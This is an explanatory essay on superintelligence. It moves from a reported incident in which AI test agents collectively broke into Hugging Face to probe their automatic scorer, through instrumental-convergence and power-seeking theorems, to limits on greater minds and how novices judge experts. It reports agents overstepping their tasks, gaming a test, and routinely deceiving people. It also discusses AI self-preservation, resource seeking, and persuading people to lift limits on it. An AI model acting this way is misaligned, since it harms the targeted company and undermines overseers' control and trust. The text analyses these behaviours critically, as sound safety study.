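In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. The guess was natural because students who break into a teacher's office before an exam usually want the answers.

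METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers the test asked for, but many of them had tasks that, through an oversight, were impossible to complete in the intended way. They believed the scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the answer by other means. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have just handed in their answers.

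An observer who took the intentional stance and assumed that the agents had true beliefs would have been baffled, because agents that wanted a passing score and knew how the scorer worked had no reason to break in anywhere. The break-in was also poor evidence of their motive, since the agents were likely to break in whether they wanted answers or information about the scorer. METR had better evidence in about 1,300 records that included the agents' written reasoning.

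What an agent writes is evidence of its goals only to the extent that it matches what actually drives the agent, and an agent that wanted to hide its goals might write something else. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives some support for relying on this evidence, because the most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks. The investigation was also limited because some of the agents' communication was missing, and METR had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable".

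The agents also differed in how they behaved. About 1,200 of them were in contact with each other, and about 700 took part in the attack. A comment on the LessWrong page of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent that refused because it thought another agent was doing something malicious. METR describes others that recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. So an agent may understand what its makers want, as GPT-4o seemed to when Thorstad questioned it, and still do something else.

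### Means that suit almost any goal

Hundreds of these agents, with many different tasks, worked together on ways of cheating general enough to help them all. They all wanted a passing score, so their final goals were probably similar. But agents with different final goals may also have reasons to want the same means, which gives us a way to predict what an agent will do without knowing its final goal.

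Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine whose purpose we don't know. If it has metal pipes, we can guess that its builders chose a hard material so that the pipes would keep their shape. If it has superconducting cables, we can guess that they carry power efficiently. We could conclude that the builders were intelligent, perhaps far more so than we are, without knowing what the machine was for. Parts that relied on physics we had not discovered would mean little to us, as the air conditioner did to the man from the eleventh century.

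In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People feel no urge to file their tax returns, for example, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want. Bostrom preferred the term "instrumental goals" for things an agent wants as means to its final goals. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some means would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

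Survival is the clearest example, since a destroyed robot can't fetch coffee. An agent also has reason to keep its current final goals, because a future self with different goals would stop working towards them. Bostrom also listed better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal might lead an agent to seek a lot of resources. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and then keep acquiring equipment to check the count, as long as no other action served its goal better.

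All these goals have exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody would deal with it otherwise. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to be clever itself. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom also stressed that a superintelligence might pursue these goals in ways we would never think of.

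Convergence makes it harder to infer an agent's final goal from its behavior. If an agent would be about as likely to gather resources whether its final goal was A or B, then seeing it gather resources is almost no evidence for one goal over the other. When a means is useful for more goals, we can predict more confidently that an agent will want it, but we learn less about the agent's final goal from seeing it pursue that means.

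That an action would make a goal more likely to be achieved is also a weak reason to take it. A lottery ticket raises most people's chances of getting what they want, yet many never buy one. Thorstad similarly notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that anyone predicting disaster from convergence has to show that many agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne draw a comparison with states, which may seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

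### Theorems about power

Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to prove that most agents would seek power. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem about agents that move between states and receive a reward in each, which Thorstad sets out in detail. They defined the power of a state s roughly as how well the agent could do from there on average, given all the reward functions it might have:

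power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula leaves out because power concerns the future. γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for agents that care more about the future. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and choose among three others. It cares only about which state it ends up in. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the other three states gets it in the remaining 18. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one option leads to a copy of everything another leads to, and perhaps more, then at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards favour the first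 option as favour the second.

Thorstad objects that the theorem counts reward functions, whereas we want to know how a particular agent will behave. Makers don't assign rewards in a random order, so 18 out of 24 is not the probability that a real machine would resist shutdown. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland had ten states, it would have the highest reward in 10 out of 13 cases, so by the theorem's logic most agents would go there and stay.

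A defender could reply that an intelligent agent would see that all the dreams were much the same and value them equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it means that we cannot predict what an agent will do from the number of states alone. The same difficulty arose when dividing the possible endings of humanity more finely changed the chance of survival. The argument might still work if there were evidence that an active agent can bring about many outcomes that differ in ways agents care about. That seems likely, but it is a claim about the world and about agents' goals, and it does not follow from the theorem.

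The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also starts from random desires, but his results agree less with Bostrom. *Instrumental Divergence* finds that a rational agent with random desires would have some bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, or give it more choices later. A bias here means only that the agent is more likely to make the choice than if it picked at random. In an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow concluded that we should give no better than even odds that the agent would choose to promote its own survival, cognitive enhancement, technological innovation or acquisition of resources.

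The bias against chance arises because a coin toss between two outcomes is worth their average, so it can never be better than the better of the two. This bias can work against seeking power. Commenting on the draft, Gallow explained that an early move that opens up more choices is favoured because it is part of more possible plans, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in a given case.

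His model assumes that knowing how much the agent likes one possible world doesn't help predict how much it likes another. With most real desires, an agent likes similar worlds about equally, which could change the results. Even the bias against chance is not necessarily comforting, since an agent might make the world more predictable by getting rid of unpredictable people.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes fewer assumptions about both desires and situations. It treats an agent's position as a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The agent maximises expected utility. All we know about its utilities is that they are not all equal, and we have no reason to expect one outcome to rank above another. If one position offers every lottery that a second offers and some others, the agent is more likely than not to choose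 the first. If the first also extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

An agent that gains an option without losing any can do at least as well as before, and may do better. Survival often adds options in this way, because a living agent can act or, much like a dead one, do nothing. Free information does too, since the agent can ignore it. Gallow had warned that one can make power valuable by definition, and Tarsney admits that his first results are elementary. But these results also imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to become more powerful.

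Most real choices remove some options and add others, and Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position an agent will choose in all such cases. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving a 1/3 chance for each of the rest. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

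An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome but only 5/6 if it makes a good one more likely, so it rules out the bad one. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 if it rules out one of the others and 1/2 if it makes the outcome it wants more likely, so it does the latter. We therefore need to know something about an agent's utilities to predict which position it will choose, and we had hoped to predict this without knowing them.

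The prediction holds up better when agents can gain absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most of these agents would find such power attractive unless they were already doing well without it or getting it meant giving up a great deal. In a world of many rivals, where pursuing power is risky and uses up other opportunities, Tarsney thinks that convergence may tell us relatively little. He doesn't claim that real machines will have anything like random goals. Power in his sense also doesn't always come at someone else's expense. For example, if everyone ordering a pizza together would happily accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

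The behaviour of present-day agents helps only a little with these questions. In June 2026 METR reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority in order to finish, or appear to finish. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This is some evidence that training has not given these agents a strong desire for power. However, they have had little prospect of gaining anything close to absolute power, so Tarsney's results would not lead us to expect much power-seeking from them anyway.

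## What can no mind do, however clever?

We may know that a greater mind can't achieve certain results even if we don't know what it wants or how it would try to get it. If no method can produce a result, it doesn't matter which method the being chooses. This is knowledge of the future by Nielsen's standard, because it takes probability away from one outcome and leaves more for the others. It is useful when we would otherwise have to plan for the excluded outcome.

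### Games that nobody can win

The firmest limits follow from logic alone. No mind, however clever, can beat perfect play at draughts (checkers), just as none can at noughts and crosses. Draughts has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many for a person to check by hand, but in *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced a computer proof that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

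One of their programs worked backwards from finished games until it had the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Others searched forward from the opening until the lines of play that mattered reached those positions. They could ignore most lines, because proving that a player can avoid losing requires only one good answer to each of the opponent's moves.

The proof includes a strategy, so anyone who copies the program's moves will get at least a draw against any opponent. By contrast, mathematicians have proved that the first player can always win at Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, but nobody knows how to do so on large boards. If you moved first against a superintelligence on such a board, you would very probably lose, even though a winning strategy exists.

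A draughts player without the program is not much better off, because the limit on what an opponent can do against perfect play helps only those who can play perfectly. Even Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues consider the greatest player ever, sometimes overlooked a losing move, though he lost only three games between 1950 and 1991.

Schaeffer and colleagues expected some people to distrust a proof that no human can read through. They had checked their results for consistency, and other people had independently verified some of them. They also argued that one wrong position forty moves deep would almost certainly not change the final result. That argument is convincing for a single random error, but less so for a bug that causes errors in many positions.

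### A message that nobody can read

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Claude Shannon (1949) proved that a cipher can be perfectly secret even against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. One such cipher is the one-time pad, a list of random numbers shared only by the sender and receiver, who use each number once and then destroy it.

Suppose the message is a single letter. The sender takes the next number on the pad, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 25, and moves the letter that many places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. A spy intercepts the letter Q. If the message was E, the number must have been 12, and if it was Z, the number must have been 17. Each number had a probability of 1/26, so

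probability of Q if the message was E = probability of Q if the message was Z = 1/26.

The likelihood ratio is 1, as it is for any other pair of letters. In the table of English letter frequencies that Shannon used, E has a probability of 0.131 and Z of 0.001. The spy should therefore think E 131 times as likely as Z both before and after he sees the Q. Being smarter would not help him, because the Q contains no information about the message.

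The result depends on using a new number for each letter. Shannon also analysed a text beginning "creases to" in which the sender shifts every letter by the same amount. The correct reading had a probability of 0.03 after one letter, 0.11 after three and 0.37 after four. After five letters, it was the only reading left.

Perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so in practice the pad has to be as long as everything the two parties will ever want to send. Even then, the spy can tell that somebody sent a message, unless the sender also transmits enciphered blanks, as Shannon suggested. A greater mind that knew the sender well might also guess the message correctly. The proof shows only that intercepting the enciphered message would not improve the guess.

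### Problems that take too long

Most ciphers in use have no such proof. Gruber explains in a paper on Shannon's work that they are safe only as long as breaking them takes too much computing, and that somebody might discover a shortcut, such as a fast way to factorise large numbers. Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, adds that outside Shannon's theory almost no conditions have been mathematically proved to guarantee that a cipher is secure.

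People who expect a cipher to take too long to break are usually relying on exponential growth. Looking ahead in a game involves the same kind of growth. If a game offers b moves at every turn, looking d turns ahead means examining about b^d positions. With ten moves per turn, that is 10^10 positions for ten turns and 10^20 for twenty. A computer a million times faster can search only six turns further. The standard method of skipping lines of play that cannot affect the result reduces the number to b^(d/2) at best. That doubles how far you can look with the same effort, but the growth is still exponential.

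Quantum computers do not remove this difficulty. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson warns at the top of his blog that they won't solve hard problems instantly by trying all solutions in parallel (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). If a problem has N possible solutions and no structure to exploit, a quantum computer needs about √N steps to find the right one, which again only halves the exponent. Factorising does have structure, and mathematicians have known a fast quantum method for it since 1994.

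A greater mind would presumably look for structure too. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go after examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games. The number of possibilities is a limit only if there is no shortcut, and it is very hard to prove that there isn't one.

The best-known open question of this kind, called P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but they have no proof.

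In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a claim in algebra related to P versus NP. If the proofs are correct, small arithmetic circuits cannot do certain calculations, and this limit applies to machines, including AI. RBC-Ukraine reported in *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* that both proofs still needed independent review and that neither settles P versus NP.

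A proof that P differs from NP would mean that no method is fast on every instance of certain problems, but the hard instances might still be rare. One of these problems is finding the shortest route through a list of places. The number of possible routes grows faster than exponentially with the number of places, yet in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest. For a delivery firm, a route 1 per cent longer than the shortest will do.

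A cipher needs more than this, because it has to be hard to break with nearly every key. The summary of *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) warns that bank transactions and nuclear secrets are at risk if AI solves P versus NP. It should have specified that the danger would come from a practical method for solving all NP problems quickly, since a proof that P differs from NP would not endanger any bank.

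People can also easily mistake an unsolved problem for an unsolvable one. Aaronson recalls a dinner guest asking whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was still several years away. He advised against being sure of such things. The next morning he read that Levent Alpöge claimed to have obtained a proof from Anthropic's models. Whether or not the claim is correct, a long record of human failure is weak evidence that a greater mind would fail too.

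### Energy and the speed of light

As far as physicists know, nothing can carry a signal faster than light, which travels about 300,000 kilometres per second. When Mars is closest to us, light takes about three minutes to get there. A mind on Mars would therefore need at least six minutes to learn of an event on Earth and do anything about it here, however fast it thought.

There is also a limit on computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a machine that erases one bit of information must give off at least

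k × T × ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

The minimum energy needed to erase one bit is tiny, but it adds up in an exponential search. Legg's short program for predicting sequences needed about 6 × 10^60 steps after reading 100 digits. If each step erases one bit, the program uses about 2 × 10^40 joules, as much as the Sun gives off in a million and a half years. For 200 digits, it would need far more energy than all the matter in the observable universe contains.

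So no mind will predict much by running that program on this kind of machine, but a mind might make the same predictions by a cleverer method with fewer steps. Landauer's minimum energy is also lower for a colder machine and does not apply to steps that erase nothing, so a computer that could run all its steps backwards might in theory avoid using most of that energy.

Neither limit restricts a greater mind much in ordinary circumstances. Twenty watts, roughly the power of a human brain, would be enough to erase 7 × 10^21 bits a second, far more than any computer of that wattage manages today. The speed of light would allow a locksmith to cross ten kilometres of city in about 1/30,000 of a second, but traffic makes the trip much longer.

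### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Chaos may set limits closer to everyday life. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a very good measurement soon becomes useless for prediction. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works out an example for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

Three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, stand at least L = 5 centimetres apart on a flat, frictionless board, and a ball bounces between them. Suppose you are slightly wrong about the ball's path. It will then hit the disc at a slightly different point, where the surface faces in a slightly different direction. The bounce doubles this difference in angle, and by the time the ball has travelled to the next disc, the angle has turned into a larger error in position:

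new error ≥ (2L / R) × old error = 5 × old error.

If the first error is the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, then after 12 bounces it is at least 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so you can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing the ball's starting position and speed much more exactly than an atom-sized error allows. Heninger concludes that no intelligence can predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

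Better instruments help little. If you know the ball's position to within about a tenth of a millimetre, you lose track of it after about four bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely lets you follow it for only eight or nine more. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the weather as another example. After about ten days, simulations predict it less accurately than the historical average for the place and season. Heninger and Johnson add that the averages of many chaotic systems remain predictable even when the details do not.

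Heninger then argued that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* disputed this step. One quoted a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. Heninger himself had described how professionals catch the ball with the flippers, then send it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back. They rarely need to know where the ball would be after 12 bounces among the discs.

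Other readers pointed out that controlling a system can be easier than predicting it. A person who guides the ball by hand can keep it bouncing between the discs for as long as he likes, because he corrects each error before it grows. Small corrections are enough because small changes have large effects in a chaotic system. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* therefore suggested calling such systems "steerable".

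These replies seem right, and they refute the claim that chaos sets a low limit on skill. They also weaken Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. A manipulator who can watch the other person's face and change his approach doesn't need to forecast the whole conversation.

But as another reader noted, an agent can steer a chaotic system only while it can keep observing and adjusting it. Chaos therefore prevents an agent from settling the details of a chaotic process far in advance with a single action. A superintelligence could not make it rain on a chosen town on a chosen day next year by releasing a butterfly this afternoon and then leaving the weather alone.

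### How sound limits fail

A proof applies only when its assumptions hold. During the Second World War, Soviet spies in the United States turned their messages into numbers with a codebook and then added random numbers from one-time pads. According to Shannon's proof, the messages should have been unreadable, but the factory that made the pads apparently printed some pages twice.

This was enough to exploit because a repeated number cancels out. Suppose the sender uses the number 12 to turn E into Q, and again to turn T into F. A spy who suspects the repetition can see that Q comes 11 places after F and infer that the first letter of the message also comes 11 places after the second. That leaves 26 possible pairs instead of 676. With longer messages, most of the remaining possibilities make no sense.

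American codebreakers worked on these messages from 1943 to 1980 in a project later named Venona. According to the NSA's *Venona Story*, they could read 49 per cent of the messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 1.8 per cent of those from 1942, when few pages were repeated. Hatch's *Venona* (2022) says that even a repeated page did not guarantee success, and that passages the mistake had not affected "could never be solved". Messages that met the theorem's assumptions therefore stayed secret, but the people sending them could not tell which ones those were.

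A limit may also rule out one way of reaching a goal but leave others open. The Soviet Union found out about Venona without breaking any American cipher. Its agent Bill Weisband worked in the codebreakers' Russian section, and another agent, the British official Kim Philby, received summaries of the translations as part of his job. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* listed ways to get a high score without predicting the bounces, including using magnets, reprogramming the machine and hiring a professional.

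We can overlook a way of doing something because of an assumption we haven't noticed making. Somebody who knew only electric fires might think it obvious that one kilowatt of electricity can't supply a room with more than one kilowatt of heat. A heat pump supplies about three, because it brings in heat from outdoors. When it is 0°C outside and 20°C inside, the maximum allowed by the laws of physics is nearly 15 kilowatts.

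Finally, our list of physical laws may be incomplete. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could not have shone for more than about a hundred million years, because no known source of energy would have lasted longer. He allowed for the possibility of an unknown source. That source was nuclear fusion, which has kept the Sun shining for more than four billion years.

Kelvin mistakenly treated the energy sources he knew of as the only ones, but the law that energy is conserved survived the discovery of fusion. We should therefore trust a general law that physicists have tested in many circumstances more than a claim that something can't be done because we know of no way to do it. Still, as Heninger says of theories in general, we have no good reason to expect a law to hold outside the range of conditions in which people have tested it. A greater mind might work in conditions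 that we have never tried, though new physics would not affect the result of a game of draughts.

### Which limits are close enough to use?

A limit is useful to us when it restricts something we care about and there is no way around it. A draughts player with the program can count on a draw as long as only the moves decide the game. Two people who use a one-time pad correctly can count on secrecy if they also keep quiet and burn the pad. As far as anyone knows, there is no way around the speed of light, but it is mostly too high to restrict the things we care about. We can reasonably choose a cipher today based on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard, but those assumptions are weak evidence about what no mind could ever do.

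A clever being is often limited first by what it has to work with. One commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argued that even an infinitely intelligent Go player, limited to legal moves, would lose to an average person who started with enough extra stones. He thought the same applied to machines in the real world, which would need information and tools as well as intelligence. We could therefore control them by limiting their information and tools, much as we can control a fire by limiting its fuel without understanding how it burns.

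Another commenter replied that such a machine would only have to beat people, not physics, and that people were busy giving AI systems as much information and as many tools as they could. Limiting what we give a machine might still work if we kept to the limit. But unlike the speed of light, that limit lasts only as long as people want to keep it, and the machine may be able to talk them out of it.

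## How can a novice tell a good expert from a bad one?

People need a way to judge advice they can't check themselves, or a clever adviser could talk them into a mistake. In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from an impostor. They would have to look at how he deals with health and disease, and judge whether what he says is true and what he does is right. Socrates concludes that only another doctor could do this, because it takes knowledge of medicine.

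Socrates was attacking a definition of temperance, and he allowed that craftsmen can usually recognise others in their own trade. Still, if his argument worked, it would support the helplessness claim, because only an equally intelligent mind could tell whether a superintelligence knew what it was talking about.

Patients who don't know medicine can still judge a doctor partly by results, because they can often tell whether they got better, just as a householder can tell whether a locksmith opened her door. They would need medical knowledge to judge whether the treatment was the right one. One recovery proves little, because some patients recover under quacks and others die under good doctors. A novice therefore needs to know how much to conclude from such results, and what else to look at.

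### Believing without the evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that everyone relies on experts whose reasons they cannot assess. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, though he had no evidence of his own for either. He could have investigated any one such belief, but he didn't have time to investigate them all. He also thought he might never be able to follow the evidence for some, such as relativity, because he had struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus.

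Hardwig argued that you can have good reasons to believe something if you have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. You don't have to know that person's reasons or be able to understand them. If we rejected this, we would have to call most beliefs in an advanced society irrational, and people would become less rational the more their society learned.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The experiment isolated and measured 47 events involving short-lived particles. Many authors of such a paper do not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

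So it could be rational to believe what a greater mind told us even if we couldn't follow its reasons. But we would need good reasons to think that its reasons were good, and Hardwig says less about where to get those. He thought a layperson could expose only the more obvious quacks by asking questions. If you ask your doctor which cardiologist is best, you are relying on another expert.

Hardwig identified experts by their long and systematic inquiry, which is easier to see than whether their conclusions are true. However, astrologers have also studied their subject for a long time. Hardwig added that the inquiry must be an effective way of answering the question, but a novice needs a way to tell whether it is.

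Laypeople may also reject an expert's opinion if they think she is biased or lying. Hardwig noticed that her motives matter more to them than to her colleagues, who can test her arguments regardless. Without such grounds for doubt, he thought, a rational layperson should defer to her even when his own objection still seems good to him. By that standard, once we were satisfied that a greater mind was competent and honest, we would have to accept much that looked wrong to us, so we would need very good evidence of both qualities.

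### Five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected to Hardwig's description of this kind of trust as "blind". He imagined a novice listening to two people who both claim to be experts and who contradict each other. The novice lacks the time or ability to become an expert himself. Goldman listed five sources of evidence that he might use:

1. The arguments that the two give for their own views and against each other's.
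2. Whether other experts agree with one of them.
3. What people who can judge expertise think of them, including any degrees or licences they hold.
4. Interests and biases that might distort what they say.
5. Their past records.

Novices find the experts' arguments hard to use because they consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which belong to the experts' field and which a novice can't check. He calls statements that a novice can check exoteric. But the novice can still notice that one expert always has an answer for her opponent, who never manages to answer her. This is some evidence that she knows more, but it is weak, because a novice may not be able to tell a real answer from something that only sounds like one. Goldman gives even less weight to speed and fluency, which coached witnesses and skilled debaters can acquire without knowing much about the subject.

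Degrees and licences are a form of agreement among experts. Examiners pass a student who has mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept, so a degree in a worthless subject shows only that the student has learned it.

An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those paid for by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those paid for by drug companies. This doesn't prove that the funding biased the conclusions, since companies may have paid for studies of their more promising drugs. Either way, a novice should not be very reassured when a company-funded report reaches no unfavourable conclusion. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect, for instance if its researchers habitually exaggerate their findings to attract funding.

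### How much does a second opinion add?

Agreement among experts looks like strong evidence, but Goldman showed by Bayes' rule that it may add nothing. Suppose an expert, Xavier, says that a treatment works. He would say so with probability 0.8 if it did work and 0.2 if it didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Then Yvonne agrees with him. The likelihood ratio for both opinions together is

4 × (probability that Yvonne agrees with Xavier if he is right / probability that she agrees with him if he is wrong).

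If Yvonne believes whatever Xavier believes, the probability that she agrees with him is 1 whether he is right or wrong, so the ratio stays at 4. Twenty more followers like her would not change it. It also stays at 4 if she follows him only 80 per cent of the time, as long as she is just as likely to do so when he is wrong as when he is right. Her agreement raises the ratio only if she is more likely to disagree with him when he is wrong.

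Goldman describes two ways she might. She could form her opinion without relying on his, for example by doing her own experiment. If she is as reliable as he is, the fraction is 0.8/0.2 and the total ratio rises to 16. Or she could check his reasons for flaws. If she then agrees with him 90 per cent of the time when he is right and 60 per cent of the time when he is wrong, the total ratio is 6.

A few independent experts can therefore outweigh a crowd. Three experts like Xavier who reach the same opinion separately have a combined ratio of 64, while a guru of the same reliability and his thousand followers have a ratio of 4. Goldman would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumed that creationists depended more on their leaders' opinions.

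A novice can't assume that experts form their views independently, because people in the same field often learn from the same teachers. He may have some reason to expect scientists to criticise one another, but if they are fairly evenly divided, he won't learn much by counting how many are on each side.

### Nine right out of ten

Goldman thought an expert's past record might be a novice's best evidence. But relying on it seems to bring back Socrates' problem. If the novice can't judge claims in the field, how can he know which of the expert's past claims were true?

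Goldman answers that a claim can be esoteric (novices can't check it) at one time and exoteric (they can) at another. In 2000, ordinary people could not have known whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell. If an astronomer keeps getting such dates right, novices can infer that she has some special way of knowing them, even if they don't know what it is. They can infer the same about a mechanic who keeps being right about what will make a car start.

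People who read Goldman's article when it appeared probably won't live to see the eclipse of 2130. They can still have good reason to expect it, because astronomers use the same methods to predict earlier eclipses, which these readers can check for themselves.

Suppose an adviser has answered ten yes-or-no questions and got nine right. You think there is a 10 per cent chance that she is an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, and a 90 per cent chance that she is tossing a coin. The probability of exactly nine right answers is

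10 × 0.9^9 × 0.1 = 0.387 if she is an expert, and

10 × 0.5^10 = 0.0098 if she is tossing a coin.

The likelihood ratio is about 40. Your odds were 1 to 9, so they become about 4.4 to 1, or a probability of about 81.5 per cent. You can work this out without understanding any of her answers.

How strongly a high score suggests expertise depends on how you found the person who got it. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about ten of them will get exactly nine right. So if you tested one expert and 999 people who were guessing, and picked someone who got nine right, the chance that you had picked the expert would be less than 4 per cent.

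Right answers to harder questions are better evidence of expertise. Goldman points out that a doctor asked which medicine a patient should take must choose from tens of thousands. Suppose only one medicine in 10,000 would work. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time is then 9,000 times as likely to name it as someone guessing, so a single right answer would raise a 10 per cent probability that the doctor is an expert to 99.9 per cent. But the patient might have recovered anyway. If 90 per cent of a doctor's patients recover and 60 per cent would have done so without her, a recovery is only 1.5 times as likely with her treatment as without it. Goldman therefore looks for systems that return to working order faster than untreated ones do.

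A novice can use a short track record to spot guessers more easily than to rank good advisers. An adviser who is right 99 per cent of the time is only about 2.6 times as likely to get ten out of ten as one who is right 90 per cent of the time. Rare mistakes are harder still to rule out. An adviser who gives a disastrous answer to one question in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of answering 3,000 in a row without giving one.

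A novice who relies on any of these figures is assuming that the next question is like the earlier ones. Somebody who forecasts tomorrow's weather well may know nothing about the climate in fifty years, and KataGo's record did not show that the ring trick could beat it. An adviser might also be honest only while someone is checking. Judging whether a new question is similar enough to the old ones can take some expertise, so a track record never completely solves Socrates' problem for the novice.

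### How people judge someone who knows more

Young children use track records to decide whom to believe. In 2004 the psychologists Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris showed three- and four-year-olds two people naming familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The two people then gave different names to an object the children had never seen. Children who had noticed which person made the mistakes tended to accept the other person's name.

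In 2007, Pasquini, Corriveau, Koenig and Harris made the task harder by varying how often each person was right. The more accurate person named 100 or 75 per cent of the familiar objects correctly, and the less accurate one named 25 per cent or none. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate person in every combination. Three-year-olds did so only when that person made no mistakes, so they seem to have noticed errors without comparing how many each person made.

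These children had an advantage over Goldman's novice because they knew the names of the familiar objects and could check the answers themselves. They then relied on the record of right and wrong answers when they didn't know an object's name. We could do the same with a greater mind by first asking it questions we can answer. The children were right to expect someone who knew the word for a ball to know the names of less familiar things, but we would have less reason to expect a mind that was right about our questions to be right about very different ones.

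People can also judge how much someone knows without being able to tell what she knows. If a stranger in a huge library walks straight to one shelf without looking at the signs, you can infer that she knows her way around, even if you don't know which book she wants. Aboody, Davis and colleagues (2021) studied such inferences in *I can tell you know a lot, although I'm not sure what*. Participants saw which actions an agent chose and judged how much it knew, although its choices always fitted several different states of knowledge. A computational model based on the expectation that agents act to maximise the value they get from knowledge reproduced subtle patterns in the participants' judgments.

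This shows that people draw such inferences systematically. But Aboody and colleagues modelled people's judgments, and a model can match those judgments even when they are wrong. Someone who had never been in the library could also walk confidently to a random shelf, and an observer could tell that she didn't know the library only from what she did when she got there.

In an older experiment, published in 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested how well people judge others who are better than they are. They gave students a grammar test, and some weeks later asked the best and worst quarters to mark five other students' answers. The best quarter's marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, against 0.37 for the worst quarter. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the marks rose exactly in step with the true scores, and 0 that they were unrelated.) So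 Socrates was partly right that it takes knowledge to recognise knowledge. But the weakest students could still tell good answers from bad ones to some extent, even though nobody had shown them the correct answers. They were judging people a little above them at a subject they had all studied, a much smaller gap than the one between us and a superintelligence.

### Where only experts can recognise experts

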